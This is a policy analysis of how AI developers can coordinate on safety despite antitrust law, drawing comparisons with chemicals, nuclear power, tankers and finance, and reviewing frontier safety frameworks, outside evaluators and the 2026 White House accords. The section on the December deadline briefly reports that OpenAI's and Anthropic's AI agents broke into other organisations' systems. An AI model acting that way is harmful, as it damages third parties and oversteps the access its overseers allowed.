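Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests. For example, they can ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission for an opinion on a plan. But Just Security notes that an answer often takes months, and that in late 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

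### Proposals for an exemption

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to exempt some safety work from competition law. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could share information and help each other assess and reduce certain AI risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI systems to reduce those risks, if they first gave the Justice Department written notice.

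The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would cover risks including help with biological and other weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, theft by hostile countries, and AI systems that people can no longer control. Developers could help each other with software, data or staff, so they could share a suite of tests for biological weapons risks. The bill would not cover tests for ordinary mistakes or bias. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists Google and the advocacy group Encode AI among the supporters.

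Companies that relied on the exemption would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce the listed risks. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase those risks overall. But the companies would not need approval in advance, the bill sets no limit on the length of a delay, and the public would not see the notice. The purpose requirement should catch most abuses, but the bill's wording is loosest for agreements to delay, which restrict competition most. The bill expressly rules out price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets under the protection for sharing information, but it doesn't repeat this for agreements to delay.

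*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption in annual defence legislation earlier in the year, before further negotiations. In September, Amodei asked that rivals be allowed to coordinate a slower pace of development.

People who had advised the bill's sponsors made the case for it in Just Security, arguing that company lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies. Meserole testified that members of the Frontier Model Forum had not discussed how to counter distillation because of competition law concerns. The article also gives an example of a delay that might benefit the public. A recent executive order asks developers to voluntarily give the government 30 days to review new models. Several companies might be willing to allow more time if their rivals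 did too, but might be afraid to coordinate.

The bill's supporters point to a similar problem in cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that competition law should not prevent companies from sharing information about attacks. Companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed an exemption the following year. Unlike a statement by federal agencies, a law can stop private companies and states from suing.

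Critics suspect that the largest developers want to protect themselves from competition. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, as his personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He argued that the regulations would make it harder for new companies to challenge existing ones, as reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

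Most of the competition experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that restricted competition. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law, which matters when technology moves quickly. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and doesn't report how many replied, so their answers are more useful as arguments than as a measure of opinion.

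Developers have already done some joint work without an exemption, as when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. For common tests and reporting rules, quick and clear guidance would probably be enough.

Joint delays are different because they carry real legal risk, and guidance would not prevent private lawsuits. An exemption for them would also be the easiest to abuse, since a delay agreed among the leading companies could protect sales of their existing models. Congress could reduce that danger by limiting how long a delay could last without government approval and by requiring each notice to be published with sensitive details removed.

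## How have voluntary safety standards worked in other competitive industries?

Several other industries have tried similar arrangements, and researchers have measured some of the results. The cases differ most in what a company lost by staying out. Most chemical companies could ignore their industry's safety programme with few consequences, but an American brokerage firm that leaves the brokers' self-regulator generally has to stop dealing with the public.

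### Chemicals: Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade group, responded in 1989 by requiring its members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme first developed in Canada.

Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as pollution and emergency planning. Companies set their own targets. For example, they had to keep reducing waste, but the code did not set an amount, and a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress, and their chief executives signed the results. The association could expel a member that persistently broke the rules, but after a decade it had never done so.

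*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of about 1,500 companies took part in 1990, and 160 in 1996, though these were large and owned about a third of the plants. The policy researcher Jennifer Nash points out that companies can enjoy many benefits of a trade association, such as its lobbying, without joining, which may be one reason so few took part.

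King and Lenox used the toxic emissions that plants have to report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The slower improvement is less certain, because it was not statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies. Few companies joined or left during the period, however, so that test might have missed a real difference. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. But none of the tests showed that Responsible Care helped members reduce pollution faster.

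King and Lenox blame opportunism. Outsiders could not easily tell careful members from careless ones, so a heavy polluter could join, gain respectability and change very little. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others less after the industry set up its programme. The companies may therefore have got the better reputation they wanted without cutting pollution any faster.

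The results for accidents are more encouraging. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants and estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different statistical method gave an estimate less than a quarter as large, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but both methods suggest that the programme helped. Companies may have put more effort into the parts of the programme that benefited them, since an explosion damages the company's own plant while pollution mostly harms other people.

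The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, which should have made it harder to join in name only. However, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either, though accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest improvement. An auditor can check only what a standard requires, so if the standard sets no limit on emissions, a plant can pass its audit and pollute as much as before.

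### Environmental management: ISO 14001

ISO 14001, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 1996, also covers how a company manages its environmental effects but doesn't limit how much it pollutes. A facility has to review its practices, make a plan, decide who is responsible for what, and have a way to correct problems. It can declare its own compliance, but ISO strongly encourages outside audits. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, and an American environmental official put the cost for large facilities at about $1 million.

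Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American facilities, of which 151 (4%) were certified by the end of 2001. They estimated that certification reduced the time a facility spent in breach of air pollution rules by about 25 days a year. The reported averages differ by only about four days a year, with certified facilities in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. Most of the estimated effect therefore comes from adjustments for the kinds of facilities that join. Several other statistical models gave similar results, but facilities chose whether to seek certification, and it is hard to correct fully for that. Potoski and Prakash's companion paper, *Covenants with Weak Swords*, reports that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than others did.

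Potoski and Prakash suspect that outside audits explain why ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care, which had none at the time. But Responsible Care later added audits and they made no detectable difference, so audits are probably not the whole explanation. Customers may have mattered too. Ford, for example, required its suppliers to get certified, so a supplier that refused could lose a major contract. Facilities that the government inspected more often were also more likely to join, perhaps because they wanted a better reputation with the inspectors.

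A certificate is worth less to each company as more of its competitors get one, but this was hardly a problem when only 4% of facilities had certificates.

### Nuclear power: inspections by rivals' staff

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. There are 22 such companies, according to INPO's chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

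The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described the methods of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2011, when it was looking for a model for the oil industry. About 20 inspectors visited each site every two years and stayed for two weeks. A third of them worked for other utilities and joined for that inspection only. INPO graded each site from 1 to 5, and once a year its president read out all the grades to the utilities' chief executives in a private room. The chief executive of a plant graded 4 had to explain the grade on the spot, and a plant graded 5 shut down.

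Bad grades from INPO also cost utilities money. Their mutual insurance company charged less to insure plants with top grades, and its board would quickly have discussed ending coverage for any utility that left INPO, though none ever had.

INPO can also rely on government enforcement. If it learns that a utility has broken federal rules, it has to make sure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission knows. In the 1980s INPO's inspectors repeatedly reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where employees had been sleeping on the job. The regulator ordered the plant to shut down, INPO criticised the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

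US nuclear plants have had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns since the 1980s, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Every utility joined, so there are no outsiders to compare them with, and the accident also led to stricter government regulation. The public can't see the grades INPO gives plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too leniently and has asked whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

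INPO had several advantages that Responsible Care lacked. King and Lenox point out that it had fewer members, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the government could punish those that misbehaved. Safer plants also make more money. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

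These incentives are weaker for companies that don't yet run a plant. Camacho reported in April that nine start-ups were taking part in a federal programme for new reactors, and only one had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. One of the others said it was too early to commit. INPO was talking to many other reactor companies, and some start-ups may join once they need insurance. Still, newcomers did not join automatically, even though all the established utilities were members.

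The oil spill commission thought drilling companies would find it harder to copy INPO than nuclear utilities had found it to set up, because drilling companies used more varied technology, worried about revealing trade secrets to competitors, and wanted assurances that cooperation would not lead to antitrust claims. But nuclear utilities had also kept to themselves before Three Mile Island. The commission was more critical of the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote safety standards for drilling and also lobbied for years against compulsory safety management systems. INPO avoids this conflict by not lobbying for nuclear power. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that industry can capture voluntary AI standards too, but think careful design can limit the problem.

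### Oil tankers: rules that a port can check

Oil tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater for stability and later pump the oily water into the sea. A 1954 treaty limited the oil content of water discharged near coasts. Later rules also capped the total oil discharged at 1/15,000 of a ship's cargo capacity, or 10 tonnes for a ship that could carry 150,000 tonnes. These limits were very hard to enforce because a crew could pump out the water at night, far from land.

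Agreements in 1973 and 1978, together known as MARPOL, added rules about equipment. Large new tankers needed separate tanks for ballast water, so that it never touched the oil. Many ships also had to be able to wash their cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water. Port inspectors could see whether a ship had the equipment and could detain it if it didn't. MARPOL was binding on shipowners in the countries that joined, so they didn't adopt it voluntarily, but it shows how much easier a standard is to enforce when compliance is visible.

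In *Regime Design Matters* (1994), the political scientist Ronald Mitchell compared limits on how much oil tankers could discharge with rules requiring them to carry certain equipment. Crews often broke the discharge limits, but by 1991 more than nine in ten tankers had the equipment required for ships of their age. Some of this equipment washed tanks with crude oil, which saved owners some oil that they could sell. Separate ballast tanks were expensive and left less room for cargo, but owners still installed them. An owner who wanted to cheat would have needed help from the shipbuilder, the insurer and the company that certified the ship.

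This comparison is unusually good evidence because the same industry faced both kinds of rule for the same kind of pollution. It is better evidence about compliance than about how much oil reached the sea, since higher oil prices also gave owners a reason to waste less.

MARPOL also forbids members from treating ships from non-member countries more favourably than others, so an owner whose ship trades with members' ports cannot avoid the equipment rules by registering it in one of those countries.

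### Finance: membership required by law

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The firms pay for it, but the law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to belong. FINRA can fine or expel firms and ban individual brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

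As with INPO, FINRA has no comparable group of outsiders to show what would have happened without it. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public records and found that about 7% of advisers had a history of misconduct. Roughly half of those who misbehaved lost their jobs, but 44% of these found new ones in the industry within a year. Anyone could have looked up their records, so publishing information does not guarantee that employers or customers will act on it.

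Critics argue that brokers should not pay for their own regulator. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, although he ran the fraud through an advisory business they had little power to inspect. Others think FINRA has too much power for a private body. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

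In 2004 the SEC also set up a voluntary programme that let large investment banks assess their own risks. In 2008, after Bear Stearns and other banks had badly underestimated the risk of a fall in house prices, the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed". The financial crisis had many causes, and membership of FINRA did not protect firms from it either, so the programme's failure is weak evidence that compulsory membership works better. It does show that a government agency's involvement is not enough if the agency leaves companies to judge themselves.

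### How AI development compares

| Standard | Benefit to an adopter | Who can check compliance | Cost of staying out | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Better reputation, probably fewer accidents | At first, only the company itself | Little | Might regulate the industry |
| ISO 14001 | Better reputation with customers and officials | Outside auditors | Some lost contracts | Enforces separate pollution laws |
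| INPO | Fewer costly shutdowns | Inspectors, other utilities and the insurer | Dearer insurance or none | Can close a plant |
| Tanker equipment | Saved oil from washing, but a loss on separate tanks | Port inspectors | Ships detained in port | Enforces the rules |
| FINRA | Permission to deal with the public | FINRA's examiners | Loss of the business | Requires membership |

Adoption was highest where companies that stayed out could lose their insurance, their access to ports or their right to trade. A benefit to the first adopter helped, but tanker owners installed separate ballast tanks without one. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* similarly reports that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have outsiders check compliance. Five cases are too few to separate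 the effects of these features, especially since INPO had nearly all of them. The strictest schemes are also the hardest to evaluate, because every company joins and there are no non-members to compare them with.

As in nuclear power, a few companies lead AI development, employ many of the people who understand the technology best, and could all suffer if one had a serious accident. AI developers already use some outside evaluators, and they could also lend staff to test each other's models, as nuclear companies lend staff to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to review each other's plants.

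However, frontier developers compete much more directly than nuclear utilities did in 1979. Like oil companies, they have trade secrets to protect and technology that changes quickly. INPO's inspectors could return to the same reactor two years later, but a frontier model may be obsolete within months. AI developers also have no shared insurer that requires safety tests, and the United States does not require a licence to train or sell a frontier model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body modelled on FINRA, but it would need a law to give it FINRA's power over companies that refuse to join.

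A standard can be effective even when competition is strong. The equipment rules worked among fiercely competitive shipowners because rivals visiting the same ports faced them too. For AI, large customers could have a similar effect through their purchasing rules, as could cloud computing companies by refusing to host untested models. A country could also set rules for every model sold there, including foreign ones. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a copy and run it privately, and policing that use is much harder than policing tankers.

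The tanker rules also worked because the equipment itself prevented pollution. A ship with separate ballast tanks has much less oily water to discharge, whatever its crew intends. A developer, by contrast, can run a safety test properly and still release a dangerous model. Safeguards built into an AI system, such as filters that block help with biological weapons, are more like ballast tanks, but they are easier to remove, so inspectors would have to keep checking that they were switched on.

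Outside certifiers could do some of this checking, but they would have to apply the same standard. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studied standards in other industries, recommends an independent study of how to accredit organisations that would oversee AI certifiers and keep their judgements consistent. Responsible Care's experience suggests that the standard should also specify the result a developer must achieve. Otherwise a certifier may confirm only that the developer has a testing procedure, not that it acts when a model fails.

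## How far have shared safety measures spread among AI developers?

By December 2025, twelve AI developers had published a frontier safety framework, a little over two years after Anthropic published the first. A year later, two developers were known to have adopted a more demanding measure, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. The White House has collected two sets of safety promises, in 2023 and 2026. No American law required any of these measures when the first companies adopted them.

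### Frontier safety frameworks

The nonprofit METR proposed the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published one that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies have since joined them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which METR updated in December 2025, lists twelve companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. That left eight of the twenty signatories without one.

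Three companies published a safety framework before the Seoul promise, and nine did afterwards. Several of the nine, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in the month of the deadline. Having a shared date probably helped, much as World IPv6 Launch helped Internet companies adopt IPv6 together. But it wasn't a flag day, when everyone has to switch at once, because a framework is useful to a company whether or not others have one, and the companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty.

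METR checked all twelve frameworks for nine elements, and the later frameworks leave out more of them than those of the first three companies do.

| Element | First three companies | Nine later companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 3 | 9 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows its policy | 3 | 9 |
| A process for updating the policy | 3 | 9 |
| Protection of model weights from theft | 3 | 8 |
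| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 3 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 3 | 6 |
| A schedule for testing | 3 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 3 | 5 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 3 | 4 |

Every later company promised safeguards and oversight, but each element that could delay a model or make testing more demanding was missing from at least a third of their frameworks. This fits the earlier argument that a duty to act on bad results is the hardest part of a suite for one developer to adopt alone. Meta, G42 and Microsoft still included all nine elements, while Cohere included four. Cohere's framework is mainly about harms such as malware and discrimination. That focus may suit its products, but it means that two companies with a "frontier safety framework" can be guarding against different things.

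METR's count doesn't measure how strict each element is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and gave them between 8% and 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%. So the companies have copied the general form of a framework much more readily than each other's strictest rules. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from much older industries, and few young industries would do well on them.

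Frameworks became weaker as they spread. Many newcomers adopted less than the pioneers had, and in February 2026 Anthropic, the first adopter, dropped its commitment to pause.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to make safety promises. These included promises on cybersecurity, research on discrimination, and watermarks for AI-generated pictures and recordings. The Verge pointed out at the time that the companies would face no consequences for breaking their promises. That September, Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI made similar promises, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Apple joined in 2024.

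Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used a detailed scoring guide to rate the sixteen companies on the eight commitments, giving credit for what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

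A company that guards its weights well but tells nobody would also have received no credit. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, so the 17% probably underestimates what they did. It is still a fair measure of what customers and rivals could see. A developer deciding whether to spend money on security could not have told from public information whether most other signatories had done so, and a commitment to act only if others do is of little use when nobody can check whether they have.

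The score also doesn't measure how much the promises changed what companies did. Some signatories were already testing their models for dangerous abilities in 2023, and they would have earned credit for continuing. Measuring the effect would require comparing signatories with similar companies that did not sign, but most of the leading American developers had signed by September 2023.

More companies signed in September, on terms not much weaker than July's. Several of the newcomers, such as Adobe and Salesforce, were not competing to build the most capable models, so a promise about how to handle such models required little of them. They were responding to a government invitation, not a law, and may have valued a place beside the leading developers at the White House for its own sake.

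### Evaluators inside the companies

The latest measure, giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, has spread from one company to another unusually fast. Amodei called for it on 12 September 2026, and within days Altman said that OpenAI would do it too. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff this access. The company likened them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

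OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire followed 32 days later. It's hard to say whether their terms are weaker than Anthropic's. OpenAI can ask for a delay in publication, a concession that Anthropic's announcement did not mention, but four organisations may notice more than one would, and a company would find it harder to win over all four.

OpenAI clearly followed Anthropic here, but it was also paying attention to legislation. On 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay, Politico reported that OpenAI was supporting the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require developers to admit outside evaluators. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, describes this and a proposal from Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI. Musk wanted rivals, including "three or four of the leading Chinese companies",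 to test each other's models before release. A developer loses less by admitting evaluators early if it expects to have to admit them eventually, and if the bill passes, its rivals will have to do the same.

Frameworks also gained a second adopter quickly. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, but the third company took another five months, and most of the rest waited for a summit to set a date. Two cases involving the same two companies don't justify a general conclusion, but they suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI watch each other closely enough for one's adoption to prompt the other's, and that other developers don't all feel the same pressure.

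METR's presence in both companies may make it easier for a third to join. An evaluator that has already negotiated access, confidentiality and the right to publish can offer the next developer a tested arrangement, much as a new user of Inspect gets software that others have debugged. Staffing may limit how far this can spread, since METR would have to hire quickly or send less experienced evaluators if every frontier developer wanted six of its staff.

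Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot by themselves change how companies behave. She wants measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders when a model fails a check, and an obligation to fix what the testers find. Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators the right to publish, which helps outsiders learn when a model fails a check, but neither company has promised that an evaluator's objection will stop a release.

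### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, through which they want to settle some of these matters. It grew out of a July 2026 essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation, modelled on the brokers' regulator FINRA, to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He argued that industry would probably have to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need first-rate staff and a great deal of computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

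The companies had first hoped for government involvement. Li Jia, summarising a report in The Information, writes that the White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order to create it. The draft stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. So the companies turned to self-regulation because the government plan had stalled, not because they thought self-regulation worked better.

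The companies' working group has not decided whether the new body should test models itself as well as write rules and accredit auditors. The Commerce Department already has a centre that does some of this testing. Some members of the group doubt that the centre has the resources to keep up and want to add tests of their own, so the two bodies would have to agree on how to divide the work. As Stan notes, nobody has explained what enforcement powers the new body would have.

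The first round of assessments would not cover Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. The working group has not yet decided who can be a member.

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Others in the industry also worry that the body could become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open models. If large customers began to require its approval, a small company would have to meet rules written by its biggest competitors.

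The plan offers a partial answer because its standards would depend on what a model can do, not on who made it. A company whose models stay below the threshold would pay nothing and would not have to wait for anyone. Hassabis's point about cost is also a partial reply, since a body that relied on small companies for funding could not afford to test the largest models. But neither point answers Gomez's objection about who writes the rules, because the founders would still choose the threshold. Giving outsiders votes on the threshold, or appointing leaders with no stake in the founders, would do more to address his objection. The working group had reportedly discussed names including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser, but had not approached everyone on its list.

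Gomez's complaint assumes that approval will be valuable. If it is mainly a burden, the companies outside have the advantage. Meta could then release models without the delays its rivals had accepted, and each member would have a reason to leave. FINRA avoids this problem because the law requires brokers to join. The founders of a voluntary body have to make approval valuable enough that members stay, but the more valuable it becomes, the stronger the case that they are shutting other companies out. Rivals that use a standards body to exclude others could also break competition law.

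There had been no public sign of the body's launch by 6 December.

### The White House's December deadline

The six companies that signed the White House accord of 29 September have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Amazon and Microsoft made promises to the White House in 2023 but are not among the six.

The accord came five weeks before the midterm elections, at a time of public alarm. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and 73% of Americans in a poll that month worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'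 Safety Accord*, 2026). They also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force, which President Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. By the end of the year, each company is to have an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, an external auditor, and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

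Trump created the SI Force in a social media post on 4 October, and it reports to him and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). According to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026), the group has 120 days, until the beginning of February, to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's responsibilities. The deadline appears to have no legal force, since no statute or published executive order seems to establish the group or give it power over companies.

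Trump issued an executive order on AI in June, four months before he announced the task force, but the government review of new models that it provides for is voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* states that this part of the order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models. The order therefore gives the task force no basis for compelling anyone to hire an auditor, and the deadline depends entirely on the companies' agreement.

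They could still have trouble ignoring it. The task force's leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive consumers, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, whose department is a potential customer. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, similarly says that under the June order developers can apparently release a model over the government's objections, but know that they might suffer legally and financially if they do. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) go further in *The strongest AI bills yet*, writing that a proposed law requiring a licence for each advanced model would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That is the opposite of what the June order allows on paper, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat a request much like a rule.

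Informal pressure of this kind makes a standard harder to spread when the rules are secret. In August the government met leading developers to agree on a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the secrecy. Anyone can read and implement an Internet standard, but a developer cannot copy rules it has never seen, and its customers cannot ask whether it follows them.

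Outsiders also need to trust whoever does the checking. The Commerce Department's testing centre, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is formally independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If rivals suspect that politics affects the results, a company benefits less from a good result.

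The deadline will test the six companies more clearly than the promises of 2023 did, because anyone can see on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI may already have met it, since the accord allows for an "auditor or evaluator" and both have evaluators in place, while the other four have more to do. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, limit the auditor to a few questions, keep the answers to itself and still meet its commitment.

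Companies are still signing less demanding pledges. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that accepted ten principles for "human-centred" AI in early December. Two months earlier, King Charles had invited developers to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. Broad principles spread quickly because signatories seldom have to change anything by a set date.

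### How new laws change the reasons for going early

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which was previously voluntary. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies know the most about the technology, so the state lets them design their own ways of managing risk, but requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it.

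SB 53 rewarded the companies that already had safety frameworks, because they had something to publish. It may also have given them a reason to promise less. A company that breaks a promise in its framework can now be penalized, where before it would only have been embarrassed, so a cautious lawyer would advise writing down only what the company is certain to do. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. It cited competition, so the timing may be a coincidence, but the incentive applies to every developer the law covers.

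California's SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

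A future legal requirement can make a safety measure worth adopting now, even if no other developer does. Suppose an audit in 2027 would cost a developer $3 million and bring it $2 million in benefits, a net loss of $1 million. Suppose also that audits become compulsory in 2028, and that the early audit would save the developer $1.5 million on the first compulsory one because it would already have organised its records and fixed the worst problems. The developer then gains $500,000 by starting early, whatever its rivals do, so the law has made the audit incrementally deployable a year before it becomes compulsory.

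Auditing early is worthwhile only if the early audit resembles the compulsory one. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that Illinois will require something quite different, the expected saving falls to $750,000 and the developer does better to wait. With these figures, it has to be at least two-thirds sure that the two audits will be similar. A state that wants companies to start early should therefore publish its detailed requirements as soon as it can.

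Congress could make those requirements more or less certain. Three serious bills were under discussion at the beginning of December, and all would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department oversee tests of advanced models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. Both it and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to check models, so a developer that already works with METR would have a head start under either bill. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies. A developer used to working with outside evaluators would probably adapt more easily to this too, but it might have to replace the ones it had chosen.

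None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a developer's spending on preparing for the Illinois audits would not be wasted if one passed. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, partly because the regulator could limit how fast a company's models improve. Developers have been least willing to accept that kind of restraint alone. But apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it early in 2027, developers would have to decide for themselves how fast to improve their models until at least the summer of 2028.
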